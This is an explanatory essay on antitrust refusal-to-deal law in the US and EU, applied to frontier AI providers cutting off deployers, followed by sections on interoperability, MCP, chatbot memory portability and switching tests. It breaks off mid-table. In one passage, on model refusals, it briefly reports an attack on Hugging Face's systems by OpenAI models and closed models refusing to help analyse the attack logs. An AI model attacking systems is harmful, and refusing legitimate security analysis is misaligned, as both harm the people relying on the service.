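*Aspen Skiing* (1985) involved two companies that ran the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado. For years they had sold a joint ticket for all four. The larger company, which owned three, demanded a growing share of the proceeds and then cancelled the ticket. It refused to sell its lift tickets to the smaller company even at the full retail price.

The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for the smaller company. The larger company had ended a profitable arrangement and turned down full-price sales, apparently giving up money to weaken a rival. A lower court had called the joint ticket an essential facility, but the Supreme Court relied on the general rule against monopolisation and did not consider the doctrine.

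The Court was much less sympathetic in 2004. A 1996 law required Verizon, the established local telephone company in New York State, to let rivals use parts of its network. Rivals complained that Verizon was not filling their orders, and Verizon paid $3 million to the US Treasury and $10 million to the rivals. A law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T, one of the rivals, then sued Verizon under the Sherman Act.

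In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), the US Supreme Court ruled against the law firm, which had sued Verizon over its poor service to rivals. The Court placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability and found Verizon's conduct quite different. Verizon had never shared its network voluntarily, so the Court could infer little about its motives from the poor service. Verizon also did not sell the public the parts of its network that rivals used. Regulators were already punishing the failures, so an antitrust court had less to add.

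The Court wrote that it had never recognised the essential facilities doctrine and saw no need "either to recognize it or to repudiate it here". The doctrine could not have helped Verizon's rivals anyway, because they already had a legal right of access. Lower courts can still apply it, but *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (Hovenkamp, 2022) argues that most federal appeals courts now demand so much proof in refusal-to-deal cases that plaintiffs can hardly win.

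### A medical start-up

In *MCI*, the Seventh Circuit set out four things that a plaintiff must prove. Virtually every court to consider such a claim had adopted them by 2002, according to Pitofsky, Patterson and Hooks (2002), in *The Essential Facilities Doctrine Under United States Antitrust Law*, an article the three lawyers adapted from a statement they filed for a company seeking access to a rival's data format:

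1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

Suppose a start-up sells software that writes up medical consultations and suggests diagnoses, using a model from one of three frontier providers. The provider then launches its own medical product and closes the start-up's account.

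The start-up would struggle to show that the provider is a monopolist, because a company with two close competitors normally isn't one, even in a market with few companies. The start-up could argue for a narrower market, such as models accurate enough to suggest diagnoses, but it would then have to show that neither of the other two providers had such a model. The provider's share of chatbot use would not prove much about that market.

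**Duplication.** The start-up cannot afford to train a frontier model, but it doesn't need to if it can buy an equivalent. Pitofsky and colleagues explain that courts do not treat a facility as essential when equivalent facilities exist. If moving to a second provider would cost $400,000 and take four months, the move could ruin a small company. The start-up might then cite a 1977 case about a football stadium in Washington, in which an appeals court said that an essential facility need not be indispensable. But the court still required that duplicating the facility be economically infeasible and that losing access to it be a severe handicap. The start-up meets the second requirement but not the first, because two other providers sell equivalent models.

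A deployer can be locked in to one provider and still have no essential facilities claim, because the doctrine mainly helps companies that have no substitute.

Closing the account is clearly a denial of access, and the start-up became a competitor when the provider launched its own medical product. The claim would be less clear if the provider had kept the account open but doubled the price, because a court would have to decide what price was reasonable.

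**Feasibility.** The provider already sells the same service to thousands of customers, so adding one back would be easy. But a later Seventh Circuit decision treated every legitimate business reason for a refusal as part of this element, according to *The Essential Facilities Doctrine in the Digital Economy* (Guggenberger, 2021). The provider might say that the start-up's software let doctors accept suggested doses without checking them. A court would then have to decide whether this safety concern was genuine or an excuse for removing a rival.

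Such a case could help public oversight by revealing internal records about an alignment decision, as MCI's case revealed AT&T's plans. But a judge might well dismiss the claim before any records came out, because the start-up has no monopolist to sue.

### Facts that would change the result

The start-up would have a much better case if the other two providers stopped serving medical customers, or if their models could not do the job safely. It would then depend on a single supplier that also competed with it, much as MCI depended on AT&T.

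The start-up would also have a stronger case if the three providers had agreed to shut it out. It could then sue under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which does not require a single monopolist. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court distinguished *Terminal Railroad* partly because the earlier case involved joint action. Joint action is more dangerous to competition, and the remedy is simpler, because a court can order the group to admit the outsider on the same terms as everyone else.

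If the provider instead required the start-up to stop using rival models as a condition of continued supply, the start-up could challenge that condition as exclusive dealing.

The provider ended a voluntary relationship with the start-up and refused to sell to it at the price it charges the public. Both facts mattered in *Aspen Skiing*, and Verizon's rivals could show neither. These facts would help the start-up prove that the provider was trying to weaken a competitor, but they would not prove that the provider, as one of three, is a monopolist.

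### A public hospital

If the provider closed the account of a public hospital that uses the model to summarise patients' records, the hospital would have no claim under *MCI*'s test, even if the provider were a monopolist and no other model could do the work. The test's second and third elements both require a competitor, and the hospital neither sells software nor plans to.

A hospital's public status does not affect whether it counts as a competitor of its AI provider. Elbow Lake and Hankinson were public bodies, and they were competitors because they wanted to replace Otter Tail as the local seller of electricity. A hospital that only wants to care for its patients is a customer, however many people depend on it. It might become a competitor if it developed its own record-summarising tool and sold it to other hospitals.

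If the hospital had instead been using the start-up's software when the provider cut the start-up off, it would be in much the same position as the law firm in *Trinko*, whose telephone company, AT&T, was the direct victim. Three justices would have rejected the firm's claim solely because its loss followed from AT&T's and AT&T could sue for itself. The other six did not decide the point.

The US government can also bring a case, as it did against the Terminal Railroad Association and Otter Tail, but it too would have to show harm to competition. If a provider kept supplying a hospital but trained its model to refuse more questions about drug overdoses, patients might suffer even though no rival lost access.

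### Is the doctrine worth keeping?

In a 1989 article, the antitrust scholar Phillip Areeda called "essential facilities" an epithet in need of limiting principles. Anyone who is refused something valuable can call it essential, and the label does not specify when an owner should have to share. He proposed six limits. Under two of them, courts should order access only in very exceptional cases and should accept a legitimate business reason for refusing it.

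In *Essential Facilities and the Law of the Hammer*, Nachbar (2023) agrees with the criticism but finds Areeda's limits too vague to help. One limit also conflicts with *Trinko*, because Areeda wanted courts to order access only where a regulator could supervise it, while the Supreme Court treated a regulator's presence as a reason for courts not to intervene.

The Court worried more broadly that companies may invest less if they expect to have to share the results with rivals, and that courts are poor at setting prices and other terms. It adopted Areeda's view that a court should not impose a duty to deal that it cannot "explain or adequately and reasonably supervise".

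Hovenkamp argues that the worry about investment applies to some refusals far more than others. His example is a company that builds an expensive satellite network to sell internet access. In what he calls a primary refusal, the company will not let rivals use the satellites to sell internet access. In a secondary refusal, it blocks rival telephone services from running over its internet connections, so that subscribers have to buy the company's own.

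The same distinction applies to AI. Suppose a company would spend $2 billion training a model and expects to earn $3 billion from it. If it had to license the model cheaply to rival developers, competition might cut its earnings to $1.5 billion, and it would not train the model. If it only had to stop shutting out rival medical software, it might lose $100 million of the $3 billion, and training would still be well worth the cost.

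Hovenkamp would leave primary refusals alone unless another body of law, such as patent law or industry regulation, gave a reason to intervene. He would judge secondary refusals roughly as courts judge tying, where a monopolist makes customers who want one product take another as well. The plaintiff would have to show that the refusal closed off an appreciable part of the second market. Our start-up's complaint concerns a secondary refusal, so this approach would give it a fairer hearing, but the start-up would still need to show that the provider had monopoly power over models.

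Guggenberger wants courts to revive the doctrine, especially for online platforms. He discloses that he has consulted for organisations whose interests conflict with those of the largest technology companies. He blames the doctrine's decline largely on the Chicago School, a movement of economists and lawyers who trusted markets more than judges, and argues that critics exaggerate how hard access is to administer. *Terminal Railroad* supports him on this last point. As Guggenberger notes, the Court told the bridges' owners to work out fair terms and used the threat of a break-up to encourage them, instead of setting prices itself.

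Nachbar's more basic objection is that none of the four elements requires the refusal to be anticompetitive. If courts added that requirement, the doctrine would be redundant, because a plaintiff would have to prove monopoly power and anticompetitive conduct, which is already enough to win under section 2. He proposes treating access as a remedy that a court can order after finding a violation on other grounds.

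He also warns that compulsory access works only when the shared facility is fairly stable. A bridge changes little over time, but a provider may replace its best model several times a year, so an order to supply a particular version could be obsolete before the appeal is over. However, a frontier provider that sells through an API already has a public price and a standard way to connect. A court could order it to treat the start-up like any other customer, which is much simpler than pricing the internal parts of Verizon's network.

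Nachbar's approach seems better for frontier models because it makes a court ask why a provider refused. A provider that refuses a dangerous customer should be treated differently from one that is eliminating a rival. But the approach would help even fewer deployers than *MCI*'s test.

### Access as a remedy in the Google search case

*United States v. Google* is a recent example of the approach Nachbar favours. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in general search, chiefly by paying companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine. He did not base this finding on the essential facilities doctrine. In September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to share some of its search index and some data on how people use its search results with "qualified competitors".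 He also barred exclusive distribution deals for Google's search engine and Gemini app.

AI companies can qualify, but like any competitor they must have a plan to compete in or with general search, meet data-security standards and pose no risk to national security. A developer that wants its chatbot to answer questions using the web could apply for data that might improve its product, but it would gain no right to use Gemini's underlying model. Our medical start-up would probably not qualify, and the hospital certainly would not.

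In January 2026, Google appealed to the federal appeals court in Washington. The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeal there the following month.

### xAI against Apple and OpenAI

A frontier provider can also seek access itself. In August 2025, Elon Musk's X Corp. and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI over the exclusive integration of ChatGPT into Apple's products. The complaint alleges that Apple has 65 per cent of the US smartphone market and OpenAI has 80 per cent of the market for AI chatbots, according to JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit*. Because the plaintiffs challenge an agreement between two companies, they can rely on section 1 of the Sherman Act and do not have to overcome the general freedom to refuse to deal.

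On 13 November 2025, Judge Mark Pittman declined to dismiss X Corp. and xAI's suit against Apple and OpenAI, without explaining why (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition*, 2025). He said this was not a judgment on the merits and that he would consider disputed facts later (CTV News, *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now*). Musk's companies also asked the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas to compel the disclosure of more evidence. OpenAI objected, and the court issued an order on the request after a hearing on 21 January 2026 (*X Corp. and X.AI LLC v. Apple Inc., et al*, 2026).

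## Refusal to supply in European Union law

European Union law would give the medical start-up somewhat better prospects than US law. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits "one or more" companies from abusing a dominant position. A company is dominant if it can act largely independently of its competitors and customers. Dominance is legal, but EU courts hold that it brings a special responsibility not to harm competition. They also presume that a company with more than half of a market is dominant, while US courts usually expect a larger share before calling a company a monopolist.

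The European Commission and national authorities enforce Article 102, and companies can also rely on it in national courts. A national court that is unsure what the Article means can ask the Court of Justice of the EU, which interprets the law and leaves the national court to decide the case.

### A newspaper without a delivery round

In the 1990s, Oscar Bronner published *Der Standard*, which had 3.6 per cent of Austria's daily newspaper circulation. His rival Mediaprint had 46.8 per cent and ran the country's only nationwide scheme for delivering newspapers to homes in the early morning. Bronner offered to pay Mediaprint to include *Der Standard* in the scheme, but Mediaprint refused. It did deliver one newspaper for another publisher, who also paid it to print the paper and distribute it to kiosks.

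In *Bronner* (1998), the Court of Justice held that the refusal would be an abuse only if it met three conditions:

1. It was likely to eliminate all competition from Bronner in daily newspapers.
2. Mediaprint had no objective justification for it.
3. Mediaprint's scheme was indispensable to Bronner's business, with no actual or potential substitute.

Bronner could not meet the third condition. He could send newspapers by post or sell them in shops and kiosks, even if readers found this less convenient, and nothing prevented publishers from setting up a second delivery scheme. The Court considered it irrelevant that *Der Standard* was too small to afford one. Bronner had to show that a second scheme would be uneconomic even for newspapers with a circulation like Mediaprint's. By the same reasoning, our start-up could not rely on being too small to train its own frontier model.

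### Television listings, sales maps and servers

The Court had ruled in a publisher's favour three years earlier, in *Magill* (1995). Broadcasters in Ireland and the United Kingdom each published a weekly guide to their own programmes and used copyright to stop an Irish company, Magill, from publishing a combined guide. Magill could not get the listings anywhere else, and viewers wanted a combined guide but nobody sold one. The Court held that the refusal to license the listings was an abuse.

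In *IMS Health* (2004), IMS sold reports on pharmaceutical sales in Germany and claimed copyright in its division of the country into 1,860 areas when a rival used a similar division. The Court held that refusing to license such a structure is an abuse if the structure is indispensable and the refusal blocks a new product that customers might want, has no justification and excludes all competition in the secondary market.

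The Court also told the German court to consider how far drug companies had helped design the map, and what it would cost them to use reports based on another one. Switching costs can therefore help show that something is indispensable. Suppose hospitals have spent years validating medical software built on one model and would have to repeat the work for any other. A software company that lost access to the model could cite that cost, even though other models were for sale.

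In *Microsoft* (2007), makers of server software wanted technical information from Microsoft so that their servers could work with Windows computers as well as Microsoft's servers did. The EU's lower court upheld the Commission's order to disclose the information and its €497 million fine. The rivals were still in business, but the court held that a risk of effective competition disappearing was enough. It also accepted that Microsoft's refusal limited technical development, so the Commission did not have to identify a specific new product that the refusal had blocked.

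### Android Auto

The Court of Justice of the EU relaxed the rules further in February 2025. This account is based on the Court's press summary of the ruling, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025).

Android Auto is Google's system for using smartphone apps on a car's screen. In 2018 the energy company Enel launched JuicePass in Italy, an app for finding and reserving charging stations, and asked Google to make it compatible with Android Auto. Outside developers adapt their apps with Google's templates, but Google had no template for charging apps. Google replied that only media and messaging apps were compatible without a specific template. It later cited security and the need to ration resources for new templates.

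Google released a trial template for charging apps while Italy's competition authority was investigating. In 2021 the authority fined Google more than €102 million and ordered it to release a final version, according to Skadden's *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* (2025). Google appealed, and Italy's highest administrative court put questions to the Court of Justice. Relying on *Bronner*, Google mainly argued that Android Auto could not be indispensable because drivers were increasingly using JuicePass without it (Van Bael & Bellis, 2025).

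The Court held that the platform did not have to be indispensable. If a dominant company developed a platform intending to let outsiders use it, refusing one of them access can be an abuse even if the outsider's app can survive without it. It is enough that the platform makes the app more attractive to consumers and that the refusal hinders competition. The growth of JuicePass and its rivals did not settle whether the refusal hindered competition, because they might have grown more with access.

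The strict condition in *Bronner* protects a company's property, its freedom to choose whom it deals with and its incentive to invest. The Court found that these interests do not justify the condition when the owner built its platform for others to use. In a passage discussed in Clifford Chance's *EU Court Rules* (2025), the Court said that one more app does not fundamentally change the economic model of such a platform.

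Google could justify refusing if a template for charging apps would compromise the security or integrity of Android Auto, or if making one was impossible for other technical reasons. Otherwise it had to develop the template within a reasonable time. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that a company's failure to answer a request may itself suggest it has no good reason to refuse.

Depending on the circumstances, the owner may charge an appropriate fee, which should take account of the applicant's needs, the actual cost of the work and the owner's right to an appropriate benefit. If a template cost €300,000 to develop, for example, Google might ask Enel to contribute, but the expense alone would not entitle Google to refuse.

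In October 2025, Italy's highest administrative court substantially confirmed the authority's decision, according to Conventus Law's *The Administrative Court of Appeal has confirmed the AGCM's decision*.

### Both tests applied to a model

A provider that sells a model through an API has built that API for third parties, so *Android Auto* seems the more suitable precedent. Noerr's *Easier access to non-essential digital platforms and other facilities* treats existing third-party access as a sign that a platform is open, and frontier providers have thousands of customers. The table applies both tests to the start-up whose account the provider closed after launching its own rival medical product.

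| | *Bronner* | *Android Auto* |
|---|---|---|
| Type of facility | Built solely for the owner's business | Built with a view to use by outsiders |
| Importance to the applicant | Indispensable | Makes its product more attractive |
| Effect on competition | Likely to eliminate all competition from the applicant | Hinders competition from continuing or growing |
| Start-up v. one of three equal providers | Fails, because it has two substitutes | Fails, because the provider is probably not dominant |
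| Start-up v. a provider with 60 per cent of the market | Fails if a smaller provider's model can do the job | Could succeed |

Substitutes matter at different stages of the two tests. Under *Bronner*, one adequate substitute defeats the claim even if the provider is dominant. Under *Android Auto*, substitutes serve mainly as evidence that the provider isn't dominant, and a company with 60 per cent of a market can be dominant despite having real competitors. The looser *Android Auto* test therefore helps a deployer whose provider is much larger than its rivals. It does little for a deployer that could choose among several providers of similar size but would find switching expensive.

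The start-up buys through an API, so ChatGPT's large share of chatbot use would not make OpenAI dominant here. OpenAI had a quarter of enterprise use in Menlo's mid-2025 survey, and the Commission has said dominance is unlikely below a 40 per cent market share. As under US law, the start-up could try to prove a narrower market.

Article 102 also covers companies that are dominant together, but collective dominance is harder to prove. In *Airtours* (2002), a merger case about package holidays, the EU's lower court set three conditions: each company must be able to see what the others are doing, must expect retaliation if it departs from the common policy, and must not face outside competitors or customers who could undermine that policy. API prices are public, so the leading AI providers can monitor each other easily. But falling prices and frequent changes of leader suggest competition, and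 cheaper open-weight models limit what the leaders can do together. Similar refusal policies would not prove collective dominance either, because the providers might each have reached the same view of a risk. If they had agreed to exclude the start-up, the start-up could use Article 101, which prohibits anticompetitive agreements and doesn't require dominance.

A model may also not be the kind of platform the Court had in mind. JuicePass worked without Android Auto, while the start-up's software cannot write up a consultation without some model. Ashurst, another law firm, reads the judgment as confining *Bronner* to infrastructure that a company owns and developed solely for its own needs. On that reading, the strict test would not apply to an API, whether or not it is a platform. *Landmark Judgment in Refusal to Deal Doctrine* argues that courts should not extend the ruling beyond digital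 platforms, and that it is unclear how to tell when a company built a platform for outsiders.

A model like Mythos 5 would be a difficult case because Anthropic offered it to outsiders, but only to selected partners. Mediaprint's delivery scheme also carried one other publisher's newspaper, and the Court still regards it as infrastructure built for Mediaprint's own business.

### Safety reasons and ordinary customers

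If the provider were dominant, the lawfulness of its refusal would depend heavily on its reasons. It could refuse a customer whose software let attackers get around the model's safeguards, because that threatens the security of the service. Suppose instead that it refused because the start-up's software might lead doctors to prescribe dangerous doses. That is a danger to patients, and the press summary of *Android Auto* mentions only technical impossibility and the security and integrity of the platform as grounds for refusal.

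An older case, *Hilti* (1991), is discouraging for the provider. Hilti, which made nail guns, argued that it had restricted supplies to protect users from rivals' unsafe nails. The EU's lower court replied that a dominant company should not act on its own initiative to remove products it considers dangerous, because public authorities enforce safety laws. A model provider has a better argument than Hilti did, since its own model would produce the dangerous advice. Even so, a court might ask why the provider had not gone to the medical regulator. Doing so would let a public authority make part of an alignment decision.

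A provider could also keep the start-up's account open but make the model less useful to it. *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets* (Zapata Sevilla, 2024) describes a "constructive" refusal to deal, where a company agrees to supply but on terms that harm competition. Under a 2021 ruling involving Slovak Telekom, the Commission does not have to prove indispensability in such cases. If a provider trained its model to answer questions about drug doses in its own product but refuse them in rival products, the start-up could argue that this was a constructive refusal. Its case would be much weaker if the model refused those questions for everyone.

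The public hospital had no claim under the US doctrine because it does not compete with its provider, but it might have one under EU law. In *United Brands* (1978), a banana supplier cut off a Danish distributor that had taken part in a rival brand's advertising campaign. The Court of Justice held that a dominant company cannot stop supplying a long-standing customer that follows normal commercial practice and places ordinary orders. Article 102 also prohibits a dominant company from imposing unfair prices or terms. To rely on either rule, the hospital would have to prove that its provider is dominant.

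### The case for a strict standard

Zapata Sevilla, writing before *Android Auto*, argues that courts should rarely force companies to share general-purpose models. He assumes that a provider is dominant and asks when its refusal to share should be illegal.

Zapata Sevilla starts from the "moligopoly" thesis of the legal scholar Nicolas Petit, which holds that large technology companies have monopolies in their core markets but compete hard for new ones. Microsoft, for instance, used OpenAI's technology to challenge Google in search. Petit would restrain companies in markets that one of them has already won and mostly leave other markets alone. Zapata Sevilla places general-purpose models in the second group. He argues that a company has more reason to improve its model if it expects to earn money from medical or legal products built on it, and that compulsory access reduces those earnings.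 He rejects the reply that the technology giants can easily afford the loss, because their profits also have to pay for failures such as Windows Phone and Google Plus.

His proposed test looks at the company's reasons for refusing, rather than at whether the product is indispensable. He thinks indispensability may be too strict a requirement for digital products, because no physical or legal limit prevents others from making alternatives. Drawing on *Aspen Skiing*, he would ask for objective evidence, such as the company giving up short-term profits to harm a competitor, and would find an abuse only when excluding competition was the only plausible explanation.

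*Android Auto* also drops the indispensability requirement and gives more weight to justification, but it puts the burden on the provider. Suppose a provider closes the start-up's account partly to protect its own medical product and partly to save computing capacity. Under Zapata Sevilla's test, the second reason would probably make the refusal lawful. Under *Android Auto*, if the refusal hindered competition, the provider would need to show a security problem or a technical obstacle, and wanting to use the capacity elsewhere would probably not be enough.

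The Court also considered the need to protect the incentive to invest, and found this argument insufficient for platforms built for outsiders. Its reasoning is persuasive for a provider that already sells API access, because the provider expected to earn money from outsiders when it trained the model. As with Hovenkamp's secondary refusals, serving one more paying customer does little to reduce those earnings. The argument for protecting investment is stronger when someone wants access to a model that the developer built only for itself.

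The ruling might encourage a company to keep its best model in-house. If the company has never opened the model to others, a complainant must meet the strict test to challenge a refusal to supply, rather than the looser test that applies to a model sold widely. Revenue from API customers will usually outweigh this legal advantage. The advantage could matter, however, for a highly capable model that is worth more to its developer as a research tool than as a product, and outsiders would find that model harder to test if it were kept in-house.

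### WhatsApp and rival assistants

The Commission has already used similar reasoning in a case about AI. Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, through the WhatsApp for Business API. AI companies used the API to let people talk to ChatGPT or smaller assistants such as Luzia inside WhatsApp.

On 15 October 2025, Meta announced that it would ban rival general-purpose assistants from the API. The ban took full effect on 15 January 2026, leaving only Meta AI. The Commission had opened an investigation in December 2025, the same month that Italy's competition authority imposed temporary measures, according to the European Commission's *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026). In February 2026, the Commission warned Meta that it might order the company to restore access. Meta let the assistants back in on 4 March, but for a fee.

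Ribera (2026), the Commission's head of competition policy, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that the fee was too high for rivals to sustain. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms it had offered before October. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever is earlier.

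The European Commission can impose interim measures only when there is evidence that a company has, at first sight, broken competition law and there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. In *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), it found that Meta appeared to be dominant in consumer messaging apps and to have refused access to infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties". The Commission worried that Meta could shut smaller assistants out while the market was still forming. It had imposed interim measures only once before under the current rules, against the chip company Broadcom in 2019.

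*EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that Meta called the order overreach and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get free use of a product that many European businesses pay for. That is a fair point about who benefits, but Meta had chosen those terms itself, and the Commission only had to order it to restore them. Meta also argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified the ban, but the Commission rejected both arguments, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

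Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August (Ferrari and Hirst (2026), in *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*). The law firm Steptoe cites an encouraging precedent for Meta. In 2001 the Commission imposed interim measures on IMS Health in a dispute over its sales map, but the court suspended them within months and the Commission eventually withdrew them. Steptoe expects the main case against Meta to depend on whether WhatsApp is indispensable to rival assistants or merely attractive to them. If the courts apply *Android Auto*, the Commission could win by showing only that WhatsApp is attractive to rivals.

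The case opens a distribution channel to AI providers but gives users and deployers no new right to any provider's model. OpenAI can reach people through WhatsApp again, but it has no new duty to sell GPT to our start-up, explain a refusal policy or keep an old model available. The Commission also found Meta dominant in messaging, where dominance is much easier to show than in frontier models. People in Europe do gain a choice of assistants inside an app they already use, which makes it easier to leave Meta AI if they dislike how it behaves.

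Even this unusually quick intervention came 145 days after the ban took effect. The start-up in our example could move to another model in four months, so an order that took as long would arrive after it had moved or gone out of business.

### Generative AI and the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is meant to avoid such delays by setting duties for gatekeepers in advance. Meta is a gatekeeper, but Steptoe explains that none of the Act's duties fitted the WhatsApp dispute. Its messaging rule, for example, helps rival messaging services rather than AI assistants.

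The Act applies only to listed types of service, such as search engines, operating systems and app stores, and generative AI is not listed. In April 2026, the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concluded that the Act was "fit for purpose" and did not need amending, although many respondents to its consultation wanted better coverage of AI. By then the Commission had designated seven gatekeepers with 23 services, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a designated gatekeeper.

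The Commission does apply the Act to AI inside services it has already designated. It is checking how gatekeepers use personal data to train models, and in January it opened proceedings on how Google must let other companies' AI services work with Android and give rivals access to search data. It also promised to assess whether some AI services should count as "virtual assistants", a service category on the Act's list. It said it would consider whether to update gatekeepers' obligations for AI as well.

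Whether a chatbot counts as a virtual assistant under the Act is debatable. Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* reports the view that it does not, because a virtual assistant gives access to other services or controls connected devices, while a chatbot mainly answers questions itself. That argument is weaker for an AI agent that books train tickets and orders groceries through other companies' websites.

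A designated assistant would have to let other companies' services connect to the same features that its owner's services can use. A medical app might then reach ChatGPT's users from inside ChatGPT. This would help the start-up find customers, but would probably not give it a right to buy access to the underlying model through the API.

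## Interoperability, portability and usable alternatives

A customer that cannot make a provider keep serving it can still prepare to leave. Interoperability helps by letting systems from different suppliers work together through common interfaces. Portability lets a customer take data, settings and other work to a new provider. But a "switchable" system could be any of four things:

1. **Same request format:** The deployer's software can send its requests to another model with little rewriting.
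2. **Exportable data:** The deployer can get its files, conversations and records out.
3. **Reusable work:** Its prompts, tool connections and stored memory are useful with another model.
4. **Adequate behaviour:** The other model does the job well enough.

A deployer can switch to a model that uses the same format, bring all its data and prompts, and still find that the new model does the job badly. For example, a benefits office might use a model to sort appeals and put urgent ones first, with instructions to mark an appeal as urgent if the claimant may lose their home. One model might treat a landlord's threatening letter as sufficient evidence, while another might require a court date. Both return an answer in the right format, so the software reports no fault.

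The Data Transfer Initiative's *Digging in on personal AI portability* (2024) suggests that moving a user's whole experience between AI services may be impossible. A model's weights and training, which are trade secrets, probably shape the experience far more than the user's own data does.

Models also differ in what they refuse. When Hugging Face, which hosts open models, tried to analyse logs of the attack on its systems by OpenAI models in July 2026, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The company used open models on its own machines instead. A common request format would not have prevented these refusals.

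### Common interfaces

In the simplest case, a developer can switch models by changing a web address, a secret key and a model name. The Data Transfer Initiative's *future of AI portability* (2025) argues for aligning API formats because this lets businesses switch providers without forcing those providers to reveal how their models work.

AI applications also need to connect to databases, calendars and other software. Without a common standard, four applications and six databases could need 24 separate connectors. If all ten support the same protocol, each only has to implement it once. Anthropic released a widely used standard of this kind, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024.

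The Model Context Protocol's documentation describes a host, clients and servers. The host is the AI application. A server is a program that provides the host with something, such as a tool for searching case files, and the host creates one client to communicate with each server. When a caseworker asks about an appeal, the host gives the model a list of available tools. The model generates a search request, the client passes it to the server, and the result comes back to the model.

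An office that builds a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server for its case files can keep the server when it changes models. But MCP covers only the exchange of information and, as the Model Context Protocol overview notes, does not dictate how applications use models. A new model might still search the files too rarely or misread the results.

The protocol itself is fairly stable. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) reports that rules introduced in July 2026 give developers at least twelve months between a feature's formal deprecation and its removal. By comparison, ChatGPT users got about two weeks' notice before OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

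Anthropic gave up ownership of MCP in December 2025, when it donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic co-founded this fund, which is part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, with OpenAI and the payments company Block. According to Model Context Protocol (2025), the foundation's board controls its budget and approves new projects, but the MCP project keeps control of its own technical direction. The Stack reports that eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, each paid $350,000 for influence over the foundation's strategy and budget.

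Under the Model Context Protocol's governance rules, two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, have the final say on technical matters. They hold the role for life, can veto any decision, and appoint and remove the core maintainers. The rules reserve no seats for companies and treat maintainers as individuals, but Delimarsky works at Anthropic, and the core maintainers include engineers from Amazon and Microsoft. The public has no guaranteed say. Its main protection is the open licence, which would let others copy the protocol and develop it separately if the maintainers began to favour one company.

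### Moving a chatbot's memory

Providers have made it easier to import memories from a rival's chatbot, which helps them win each other's customers. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* gives users a prompt to paste into their old chatbot, asking for everything it has stored or learned about them. They then paste the answer into Claude, which turns it into separate memories. Users can also ask Claude to write out its memories and take the text to another provider.

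Google launched similar tools in March 2026. *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) presented them as a way to avoid starting again with an assistant that has no information about the user. Gemini can also import whole conversations from ChatGPT or Claude, in files of up to 5 gigabytes.

With these tools, the old chatbot writes the list of memories, and the user can't easily tell whether it left something out. Anthropic calls its import feature experimental and warns that Claude may not retain personal details unrelated to work. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* excludes work and school accounts, so our benefits office could not use it. It also excludes the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, where people have unusually strong legal rights to move their data.

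A common format would make transfers more reliable. The Data Transfer Initiative, which promotes portability, says on its page *AI & Data Portability* that it has written one for AI conversations, covering messages, context and metadata. The new model would still have to interpret the data it received.

Exports can create privacy problems too. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) warns that a readable file of everything someone has told an AI could endanger them if the wrong person obtained it. It describes Selective Memory, a tool from the Center for Democracy and Technology that runs on the user's device and flags sensitive conversations so the user can choose not to transfer them. The benefits office would also need to choose which records to transfer, because its records describe claimants' health and finances.

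### What European law lets users take

EU law gives people and businesses several rights to move data, but no right to a new model that behaves like the old one.

| Law | What it offers users of AI services | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Personal data that they provided or that the service observed | Data the model inferred or generated |
| Data Act | A business customer's inputs, outputs and related data from a cloud service | The provider's trade secrets |
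| Digital Markets Act | Data from gatekeepers' designated services | Generative AI is not a listed service |
| AI Act | Documentation for companies that build on a general-purpose model | No right to move data or work |

The GDPR's gap matters because much of what an assistant remembers about a user is inferred. The AI Downside's *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026) adds that the law rarely forces a company to provide an export button. People can request a copy of inferred personal data under a separate right of access, but the copy may not be in a form another assistant can use. The portability right also belongs only to individuals, so the benefits office could not use it against its provider.

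The Data Act is more useful to the office. Its definition of a cloud service is broad enough to cover many hosted models, though it does not name them. The office could take its prompts and the model's answers, but the provider could probably keep the weights of a fine-tuned version. The Act requires providers to help customers get comparable results after switching, but this applies only to infrastructure, not to a model's answers.

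### An exit test for a benefits office

The office can test whether another model is good enough before it needs to leave its current provider. Suppose it receives 40,000 appeals a year, 5 per cent of them urgent. It first exports its prompts, sorting rules, tool definitions and case records, along with the current model's past answers and any staff corrections, and stores them outside the provider's systems.

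It then reruns 2,000 past appeals on both models, choosing 600 urgent appeals and 1,400 others at random. It adds a separate batch of difficult ones, such as handwritten letters, appeals in other languages and accounts of self-harm. Caseworkers who have not seen either model's answers decide how each appeal should have been sorted. Checking only whether the second model agrees with the first would be quicker, but it would treat the first model's mistakes as correct.

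The results for the main sample might look like this:

| | Current model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
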